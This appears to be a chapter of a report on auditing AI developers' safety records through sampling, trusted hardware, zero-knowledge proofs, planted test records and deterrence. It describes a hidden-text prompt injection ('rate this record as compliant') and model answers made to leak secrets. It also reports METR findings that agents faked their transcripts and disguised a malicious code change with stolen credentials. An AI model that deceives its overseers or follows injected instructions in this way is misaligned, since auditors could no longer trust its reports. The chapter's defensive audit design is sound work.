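A computer could review the records without any person seeing them. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so neither the operating system nor the company running the machine can read it. Before sending in anything secret, outsiders can use *remote attestation* to check what software the environment is running. The processor hashes the loaded software and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The signed statement includes a new random number supplied by the checker, so nobody can reuse an old statement.

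Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using such hardware to assess grant applications with a language model. The same design could work for safety records:

1. The auditor loads its questions and a language model that both sides accept. Both sides check the attestation.
2. The developer sends in the records in encrypted form, with their salts and inclusion proofs.
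3. The program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the published root.
4. The language model reads each record and answers the auditor's questions.
5. The hardware signs the verdicts together with the hashes of the records, the questions and the model. It releases no other information about the records.

In this design, the developer does not see the questions and the auditor does not see the records. Disclosure no longer limits the sample size, so the program can read all 10,000 records. The remaining limit is review sensitivity, d.

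Suppose 50 records are bad, and the language model flags 70 percent of them along with 2 percent of the good ones. It would flag 35 bad records and 199 good ones, and the auditor could then read these 234 records on the premises. A random sample of 300 would contain only one or two bad records on average, but it would still be worth drawing because it could reveal kinds of fault that the language model misses.

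The developer writes the records, so it could try to manipulate the language model. For example, it could hide an instruction such as "rate this record as compliant" in white text on a white page, which people can't see but a program can read. Bicakci's design strips out hidden text, logs anything suspicious, and keeps hashes of both the original and the cleaned version. He accepts that no filter will catch every trick.

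The language model's verdicts could also leak secrets. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers amount to 1,250 bytes, enough for about 200 words of text, and a dishonest auditor could write questions that made the model encode part of a record in its answers. The developer could prevent this by inspecting the questions first, but would then learn the auditor's methods. A neutral intermediary could inspect the questions instead.

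Attestation shows which program ran and on which records, but not whether the program judged them well. Bicakci says this and lists what users still have to trust, including the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and the service that checks the attestation. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and he thinks some governments might be able to forge attestations. He suggests using chips from several manufacturers for important decisions. It would also be sensible to keep the machine out of the developer's own data centre, because physical access makes attacks easier.

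Trusted hardware adds little computing time. In 2024, Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, which supports five arrangements for testing a model on private questions. Three rely on trusting the model's owner, the owner of the questions or a third party. The other two use trusted hardware or secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides compute a result together while each keeps its own data hidden. The researchers compared these two with an ordinary computer run by a trusted third party, using the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Trusted hardware increased the time per question by about 1 percent. Multi-party computation took about 230 times as long and sent 199,000 gigabytes of data, compared with 26. Its fastest versions also rely on both sides following the protocol honestly, which an auditor can't take for granted.

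In August 2026, outside organisations used the hardware approach to test a commercial Gemini Flash-Lite model from Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers were the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's software coordinated the work. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

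The 2026 trial shows that two organisations can protect real secrets from each other during a test. But it ran on Google's own cloud, so the company under evaluation also operated the machines. A records audit would be more convincing on a cloud that neither side runs. The US government is also interested in the approach, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on tests in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential.

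Getting the organisations to agree may be harder than the computing. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of work on OpenMined's system, reports that participants struggled more with approvals, unclear rules about how the system would enforce policies, and understanding what the security guarantees meant.

### Proving a property of a closed record

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can prove a claim about a record without opening it. Suppose its safety framework allows it to approve a model's release only after the model has scored below 20 percent on a test of hacking skills. The developer and auditor agree on a short program. Its public inputs are the 20 percent threshold and the nightly roots that the developer published on 11 and 12 August. Its secret inputs are the evaluation record, the approval record, and their salts and inclusion proofs.

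The program checks that the evaluation belongs to the 11 August root, that the approval was new on 12 August, that both records list the same model version, and that the score is below 20 percent. The developer runs the program and produces a proof that every check passed. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing either record. The auditor also learns that the score was on file by 11 August, whatever date the developer wrote on the evaluation.

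A more ambitious program could check the whole list to confirm that no other run of the same test on that model scored 20 percent or more. This would catch a developer that ran the test five times and cited only the best result, if all five runs were on the list.

In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a proof system called ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a film recommender. A company using ZkAudit commits to its training data and model, proves that it trained the model on those data, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. Proving one training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second.

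| Question in ZkAudit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Where does a film rank in the recommender's list, to within 5 percentage points? | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do any of about 1,000 training images resemble a copyright holder's? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the company had trained the recommender differently? | $8,456 |

ZkAudit hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture. It also can't detect whether someone tampered with the training data before the company committed to that data.

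Checks on safety records should take much less computation to prove. A single pass through an image classifier can take hundreds of millions of multiplications, whereas the program for the hacking test needs a few dozen hashes and a handful of comparisons. Each hash takes a relatively large amount of computation to prove, but the program uses very few.

If proving a property takes this little computation, the developer can prove it for all 10,000 records without opening any. The auditor can then reserve the 300 full openings for questions that require judgement, just as it can when a program checks every record's open fields.

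A proof can establish that a score was below the threshold before the approval, but it can't settle many important questions, such as whether the reasoning behind the approval was sound. The test may have been too easy, or the testers may have given up too soon. A language model could give an opinion on such matters, and in principle the developer could prove which model gave it. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving the complete computation behind a language model's output. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that such proofs still required far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, so he preferred trusted hardware.

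### Valid proofs that mislead

A valid proof can still mislead the auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examines nine published schemes in which a company proves that a hidden model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. Six were at least partly vulnerable to a company that prepared its training data with the audit in mind. The cryptography was sound in every case, but the proofs covered only the training procedure or the model's performance on a particular set of test questions, while users would want to know how the model behaves in general.

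A company that knows an accuracy audit's test questions in advance can cheat by putting them in its training data with the correct answers and surrounding each with many slightly different examples that have wrong answers. A model trained honestly on these data passes the audit but gets most other questions wrong. In one experiment, the model was more than 99 percent accurate on the audit questions and less than 30 percent accurate on new ones from the same source. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reliably reveal the manipulation.

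A company can carry out another attack without knowing anything about the audit. It can prove that it trained a model with a method that limits how much the model reveals about any one person. The method's guarantee assumes that each person appears in the data once. If the company copies someone's entry many times, the proof remains valid but that person loses much of the promised protection.

The paper's remedy for accuracy and fairness audits is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws new test questions. The company then proves how the model performed on them. With 10,000 questions, the auditor has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of rejecting a model whose error rate is within the agreed limit, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting one that exceeds the limit by more than four percentage points.

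If a developer knows in July exactly what it will have to prove in October, it can tailor its safety records to the proof. For example, it could pick a hacking test that its model was bound to fail, record a score of 12 percent, and truthfully prove that the score was below 20 percent. The auditor should therefore choose some of the properties to be proved after the developer has committed to its records, and vary them from quarter to quarter. Proofs about long-known rules are still useful, but mainly for catching carelessness.

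### Letting the developer do most of the scoring

Some questions, such as what share of a model's answers were harmful, require judging thousands of items. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the auditor can leave most of this work to the developer without trusting it. Let g be the gap between the largest error in the developer's claim that the auditor would tolerate and the smallest error it wants to catch. Working alone, the auditor would have to score about 1/g² answers to estimate the share. With the developer's help, it needs to score only about 1/g.

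In the simplest version, the auditor picks about 1/g² answers at random and the developer scores all of them. The auditor checks that the average score matches the developer's claim, then rescores a few of the answers. Ignoring constant factors, if g is two percentage points, the developer scores 2,500 answers and the auditor rescores 50. To hide an error of two points, the developer would have to give false scores to about 2 percent of the sample. Fifty random checks would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false score, and 150 checks would have about a 95 percent chance.

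This reduces disclosure as well as work, because the auditor opens 150 transcripts instead of 2,500. The developer should commit to all its scores before it learns which ones the auditor will check. However, the method is for estimating averages and wouldn't help find a single forged approval.

The auditor's workload also depends on how often honest people disagree. The developer's staff and the auditor may score the same answer differently, particularly when judging whether something is harmful. Couteau and colleagues use κ for the upper limit on the average difference between the two sides' scores. Their method works if g is more than twice κ, and the auditor then has to score about g/(g − 2κ)² answers. If g is 2 percent and the two sides disagree on one answer in 200, the auditor has to score about 200 answers instead of 50. If they disagree on one in 100, the method no longer works for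 a g of 2 percent. If they disagree on one in 20, it can catch only errors of more than ten percentage points.

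## Judging the opened records and acting on the result

The auditor now has 300 opened records and must decide which are bad, using the procedure both sides agreed to before the draw.

### Four checks on each record

1. Verify the opening. The auditor repeats the selection and recomputes the hashes. NoCherry, the program by Karamuk and colleagues, also labels any extra records separately, so that a developer can't pass off a flattering volunteer as part of the sample.

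2. Compare the record with the written rule. "Adequate testing before release" leaves too much room for argument. A better rule says that an authorised manager may approve a release only after every required evaluation has finished, and it lists borderline cases, such as an evaluation that ended on the day of the approval. The criteria can change a result a great deal. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a search with narrow criteria found that at least 20 percent of the agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria came out at around 50 percent.

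3. Trace the record to outside evidence. The reviewer compares an approval with the signature system and an evaluation with the computing logs, and sometimes asks the person who signed. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of their own activity. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST", because a hidden process had supplied a different output. A hash check would not have revealed this.

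4. Classify the fault, as in the table.

| Class | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | An approval names the wrong model version, but the evaluation, signature and release all concern the right one | Add a correcting record |
| Procedural | A manager signed two days before the evaluation finished, and the result later supported the release | Find the cause and check similar records |
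| Substantive | A manager approved a model that had failed a required evaluation | Report it at once and open every approval |

All three classes count as bad records. The class affects only the response, so the developer can't reduce the tally by arguing that a breach was a typing error. If only outside evidence reveals a fault, the auditor should report it separately, because the detection probabilities cover only faults that a reader can see in the record itself.

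The cause of a deviation matters as well as its class. The PCAOB asks financial auditors to consider whether a deviation came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or a deliberate act, and a deliberate act calls for a wider investigation. Five approvals with the wrong date may be five separate mistakes, or one manager may have backdated all of them.

Whoever makes these judgements has to be independent of the developer. deVadoss points out that a company that controls how the sampled cases are judged can corrupt even a perfectly random audit. US health regulators face this problem when a hospital or other provider settles a case with the government and agrees to outside reviews of its billing. According to the *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs* from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the provider chooses the reviewer, but the inspector general can usually reject the choice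 within 30 days and can ask for a replacement later. An AI regulator could have the same veto.

### Records the developer refuses, loses or cannot read

A selected record that the developer doesn't produce counts as bad. Financial auditors have a similar rule. Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, auditors who can't apply the planned procedure or a suitable alternative to a selected item should ordinarily treat that item as a deviation. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, uses the stricter word "shall".

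If a provider can't find the documents for a selected claim, the health inspector general forbids it from dropping the claim or substituting a spare. The reviewer counts the whole payment as an error. Spares are allowed only in limited cases, such as when the claim should never have been on the list and the reviewer can remove all similar claims too.

If the invented developer could replace missing records with spares, it could claim to have lost every bad record in the draw. With 50 bad records among 10,000, the auditor's chance of seeing at least one would fall from 78 percent to zero.

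The rule is hard on honest developers with poor archives. If a developer has accidentally lost 1 percent of its files, a sample of 300 will include about three of the lost ones. The auditor should still count these, but also ask how they went missing. The PCAOB says auditors should consider whether the reason for a missing document changes their view of the risk of fraud or of the integrity of managers and staff. Three test logs lost to one broken disk are much less worrying than three missing approvals by the same manager.

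Hashes help the auditor treat damaged files fairly. If a file no longer matches its hash, the developer can look for a backup, and the auditor can accept any copy that does match, wherever it came from. The contract should set a deadline for finding backups, perhaps five working days. If the file matches its hash but contains only gibberish, the developer committed to gibberish, and the record is bad.

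### False alarms

Review sensitivity, d, measures how well reviewers catch bad records. Reviewers can also mistake good records for bad ones, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that this happens when a reviewer opens a good record.

With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, an audit that opens 300 records, all of them good, produces 300 × 0.02 = 6 false findings on average and has a 99.8 percent chance of producing at least one. An audit that treated every flag as a breach would therefore wrongly fail almost every honest developer.

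Suppose 100 of the 10,000 records are bad and d is 0.7. The sample will contain about three bad records and 297 good ones. Reviewers will flag about two of the bad records and six of the good ones, so only about a quarter of the flags will be right.

The PCAOB treats this kind of error mainly as wasted effort, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. That holds for a safety audit only if the further work comes before anyone announces a breach. A first reader should therefore only flag a record, and a second person should decide whether the flag becomes a finding. If the second person rejects nine in ten false flags, the average number of false findings falls from six to 0.6 per audit, but an audit still has a 45 percent chance of producing at least one. The developer should also have a few days to reply with evidence.

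Published false-alarm rates are not always comparable. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI systems on scientific papers, reports the share of a system's flags on clean copies that were clearly false. For most systems this was below 10 percent. With a more structured prompt, one model's false flags fell from 12 to nine, but its rate rose from 9 to 13 percent because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. By the same measure, a reviewer who was given 300 good records and flagged six would have a rate of 100 percent, because all six flags were false, even though only 2 percent of the records were flagged.

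### Planted test records

The auditor can measure both kinds of error by mixing test records with known answers into the real ones. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, records whether screeners notice, and gives them feedback.

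Someone on the auditor's team could alter copies of real records. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) provides useful examples of alterations to scientific manuscripts, such as changing a number in the abstract so that it contradicts the results, or reversing a conclusion but leaving its supporting statements unchanged. In an evaluation log, the summary could give a failure rate of 2 percent while the results table still shows 12 percent.

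Planted test records have no valid opening, so a reviewer who ran the hash check would spot them. One person should therefore check the hashes of the real records, mix in the test records, and pass them all to the reviewers. The same person removes the test records before anyone counts the results.

The test also needs correct records, since a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise score perfectly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) pairs each planted fault with a correct version and subtracts the false-alarm rate from the catch rate, so flagging everything scores zero. A catch counts only if the reviewer gives the right reason.

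Documents assumed to be clean may contain real faults. In one trial in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), an AI auditor reported six faults in a document, none of them planted, and nobody established whether they were real errors or the auditor had invented them. An adjudicator has to check such flags before counting them as false alarms.

A small test gives only a rough value for d. If readers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 70 percent, but the true figure could be from about 46 to 88 percent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 percent. The auditor could plant 25 faults a quarter and reach 100 in a year. The false-alarm rate takes less work to measure, because most of the 300 real records are good and the adjudicator has to examine every flag anyway.

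Planting bad records can also make reviewers better at catching them, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and bad records should be rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports lower detection when, for example, 2 percent of images contain a target than when half do. A test in which half the records were bad would therefore probably overstate d. False alarms also fall when targets are rare, because people become less willing to report a target.

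In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in only 10 percent of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and told the students afterwards where the T had been, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. If reading records works similarly, an auditor who plants only wrong dates may help reviewers find wrong dates but not other errors.

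### METR's experience with AI reviewers

Some records are too long for people to read. Many of the transcripts that METR studied at OpenAI were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 250 hours to read four million words. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

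The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for faked activity failed to flag the agent that had started the message board, although that agent had faked activity too. METR tried to check the work by hand, but both the transcripts and the agents' reports were hard to follow.

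The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change an innocent-looking description. The reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so METR was partly using a model to investigate copies of itself. METR did not notice the reviewers lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. It thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors. It also said an investigation like this without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

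An auditor of safety records can reduce some of these problems. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, an AI auditor did reasonably well with one to ten documents at a time but very badly with 48, so records should go to the AI in small batches. The AI should also quote the passage behind each finding, so that an ordinary program can check that the passage appears in the records. This catches invented evidence, but not a misreading of real evidence or a fault the AI overlooked.

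### Whether AI reviewers make sampling unnecessary

If an AI can read all 10,000 records, there is a strong case against sampling only 300 when breaches are rare. Suppose one approval is forged, and people and AI both recognise 70 percent of the forgeries they read. People who read 300 random records will find the forgery about 2 percent of the time, whereas an AI that reads everything will find it 70 percent of the time. As reading gets cheaper, cost becomes a poor reason to stop at 300.

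Even if an AI could read every record, confidentiality would still be a reason to sample. The developer would have to expose every record to the AI, and whoever runs the AI could see them all unless it ran inside trusted hardware. People would also have to check the records the AI wrongly flagged, about 200 if the false-alarm rate is 2 percent.

A full reading also doesn't protect against faults the AI can't recognise. If it doesn't understand that a certain kind of test is worthless, it will pass every record of that kind of test. Planted records can reveal this weakness only if the person planting them thought of it.

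People can find bad records that an AI reviewer missed by opening a random sample of the records it cleared. In the example of review inside trusted hardware, the language model cleared 9,766 records, 15 of which were bad. If people open 300 of the cleared records at random, they have a 37 percent chance of opening at least one of the 15. If the AI had missed 100 bad records of the same kind, the chance would be over 95 percent. If the developer can accept exposing every record to an AI, the best arrangement is therefore for AI to read everything and people to read a random sample. If it can't, the auditor can still use AI to help read the 300 sampled records.

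### After a finding

Suppose the auditor draws 300 records from the full list of 10,000 and confirms that two are bad because they contain exceptions that nobody with authority had granted. The commitment still covers the other 9,700 records, so the developer can't alter them while the auditor decides what to do.

The auditor should first estimate how many of the 10,000 records may be bad. Two bad records in a sample of 300 suggest a total of about 67, with a 95 percent upper limit of just over 200. A second draw of 300, with a new beacon value, would narrow the range. If it turned up three more bad records, the combined result would be five in 600, which suggests a total of about 83, with an upper limit of about 170.

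Because both bad records are exceptions, it would be better to open the developer's whole stratum of 160 exceptions and incident reports. The first draw will have opened about five of them, and opening the other 155 would replace the estimate with an exact count for that group. Those openings would give no information about the routine logs, so the second draw may also be worth doing.

A larger sample can show that a problem is less common than it first seemed, but it can't cancel the original finding. If the second 300 records are all good, the estimate falls from 67 to 33, but the two unauthorised exceptions are still breaches.

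Some of the health inspector general's older agreements call for a first sample of 50 paid claims. If the net overpayment is at least 5 percent of the amount paid for those claims, the reviewer draws a larger sample and examines the billing system to find where the errors arose. More recent agreements call for a sample of 100 claims and set no threshold. The provider repays every overpayment found and considers whether the law requires more sampling, and the reviewer examines the process that led to each overpayment.

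A threshold is sensible for clerical faults in routine logs. The newer approach is better for substantive faults, because a single improper release may matter more than 50 missing dates. The contract could require the auditor to report a substantive finding to the board and the regulator within three days, while the follow-up continues. If the model is already in use, the developer also needs to run the missing evaluation immediately.

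A developer that has failed will want another audit to show that it has improved. But a bad developer that keeps taking tests will eventually pass one by luck, just as it would with hidden re-drawing. deVadoss describes a remedy in which the permitted error is 2.5 percent for the first test, 1.25 percent for the second, and half as much each time after that, so the total never exceeds 5 percent. To rule out a 1 percent share of bad records, the first three audits would need clean samples of about 367, 436 and 505 records. He notes that this eventually makes it very hard for even a good developer to pass. Publishing every result, including the failures, is simpler and lets readers judge the latest pass for themselves.

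### What the public statement should contain

"The auditor found no breaches" is true of a clean audit, but most readers would take it to mean that there were none. A fuller statement might read:

> The developer committed to 10,000 safety records for July to September. The auditor opened all 40 release approvals and a random 260 of the other 9,960 records. The developer produced all 300, and the auditor found none of them bad. The auditor's reviewers catch about 70 percent of planted faults, so they could have missed a bad approval. Up to about 160 of the other 9,960 records could also be bad (95 percent confidence). The serial numbers had no gaps, but the auditor could not check for evaluations run outside the logging system.

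If reviewers made no mistakes, the limit would fall from 160 to 112. The statement should also give the commitment and the beacon value, so that anyone can repeat the selection. It should include the written rule, so that readers know what counted as a breach, and give separate counts for records picked for cause, unresolved records and restricted fields.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack opens with a sentence saying that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The auditor should write a similar sentence in the audit statement. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Reporting a count of restricted fields leaves less to the auditor's discretion.

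The companies in that exercise could also have withdrawn partway through for any reason. In a sampling audit, this would let a developer leave as soon as the sample included records it didn't want to open. The auditor should announce each audit when the developer commits to its records, and publish a statement even if the developer withdraws. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval, and an auditor could do the same.

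### When honesty pays

The deterrence rule mentioned in connection with small samples comes from the developer's average result. With G again the gain from an undetected breach and R the loss if the auditor catches it, the developer gains G with probability 1 − P and loses R with probability P. On average, the breach therefore brings in

(1 − P) × G − P × R.

Honesty brings in nothing extra, so it is at least as good when this amount is zero or less. Rearranging gives

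P ≥ G/(G + R), or R ≥ G × (1 − P)/P.

At P = 3 percent, this gives the earlier figure of about 32 times G, which assumes that reviewers recognise every bad record they open. If they recognise only 70 percent of them (d = 0.7), the chance of being caught falls to 2.1 percent, and R must be about 47 times G.

The auditor can do much better by opening all 40 release approvals. The chance of being caught is then 70 percent, and R needs to be only 0.43 times G. If releasing a model early were worth $10 million, the loss would have to exceed about $4 million, compared with $466 million under the uniform draw.

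The formula assumes that a developer loses its gain if caught. But a company that released a model early may keep the customers it won even after it is caught. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) makes the harsher assumption that the gain is kept, in its design for a market where owners of idle computers run AI models for pay. R must then be at least G divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 2.1 percent, the minimum R rises only from 47 to 48 times G. If it is 70 percent, the minimum rises from 0.43 to 1.43 times G.

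A flat fine may also fail to deter repeated breaches if the developer keeps its gains. Suppose reviewers are perfect and the fine is 40G, where G is the gain from one breach. This fine deters a single breach but not 50, because the developer would gain 50G and pay the 40G fine only 78 percent of the time. The fine should therefore rise with the number of breaches.

The calculation also depends on the developer caring only about its average result. A cautious company that fears a ruinous penalty may need less deterrence than the formula implies. A company that expects to fail unless it releases first may need more, because it can't lose more than it has. Managers' incentives may also differ from shareholders', since a manager can collect a bonus for an early release while the company pays the fine.

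Deterrence also depends on how reliably the regulator imposes the sanction. If it does so only half the time, the sanction must be twice as large to have the same effect, but laws usually set a maximum. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU AI Act's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover would be €600 million. If that were the whole loss, a 3 percent chance of paying it would deter only gains of up to about €19 million. Bad publicity and lost contracts would add to R, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

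The auditor doesn't know G either. The developer may not know it, because the value of beating a competitor by two weeks depends on what the competitor does. A sample size that only just satisfies the formula is therefore risky. Hidden re-drawing would make the formula useless. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if P is 10 percent, five hidden attempts raise the required loss from nine times the gain to 99,999 times.

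Larger penalties also make false alarms more expensive. Lin and Zhang show that auditing more often, or putting more money at risk, raises expected losses by the same proportion for honest and dishonest participants. In their model, if a worker can gain at most one job's pay by cheating and will tolerate losing 1 percent of honest income to false accusations, the judge's false-alarm rate must be no more than a hundredth of its detection rate. If d is 0.9, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.9 percent. Their market is very different from a safety audit, but a developer that had to pay for six false findings every quarter would have good reason to refuse the audit. Penalties should therefore follow only confirmed findings.

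### A developer that anticipates the auditor

The deterrence formula takes P as fixed, but an auditor who can choose whether to inspect may change it. If the developer always complies, the auditor is tempted to save effort by not inspecting, and once inspections stop, the developer is tempted to breach. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In the standard version in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, so some breaches continue.

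The auditor can do better by publicly binding itself to a random inspection rate, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. The developer can then no longer hope that the auditor will relax, and a high enough rate makes compliance its best choice. Where false alarms are possible, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies if the inspector has announced the procedure to it in advance. A contract that fixes the sample size and leaves the selection to a beacon commits the auditor in this way.

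The developer may also be able to tell when the auditor has no inspections left, a case that *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models. Suppose the auditor can inspect only one quarter in four, the developer sees each visit, and the developer loses as much by being caught as it gains from a successful breach. The auditor's best plan is to inspect the first quarter with probability 1/5. In each later quarter, if it still has its inspection, it uses it with probability 1/4 in the second, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The probability that it uses the inspection before the last quarter is therefore 3/5. Even if the auditor commits to this plan, the developer complies only until the visit and then breaches with no risk of being caught.

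No penalty can deter a developer that knows the year's only inspection is over. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, with a public random device triggering them. If a beacon gave each quarter a 25 percent chance of inspection, the developer would never know it was safe. A loss of more than three times the gain would then deter a breach in any quarter, provided an inspection was certain to find it.

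A committed audit with a draw every quarter avoids the problem for its main sample. The problem could still arise with any extra power the auditor can use up, such as a right to close the list early once a year. The auditor's right to sample old lists again also helps, because a breach in July can still be found after the October draw.

A developer that knows the sampling plan will prefer to break rules where the auditor rarely looks. Suppose the auditor opens half of the exceptions and incident reports but only 180 of the 9,800 routine logs, and reviewers make no mistakes. If an improper exception is worth $1 million to the developer and a skipped routine test is worth $10,000, the penalties needed to deter them are $1 million and about $530,000, so a single penalty of a little over $1 million would deter both. But if skipping a test were worth $100,000, the penalty would have to be about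 $5.3 million. The auditor would then need either a larger penalty or a larger sample of routine logs.
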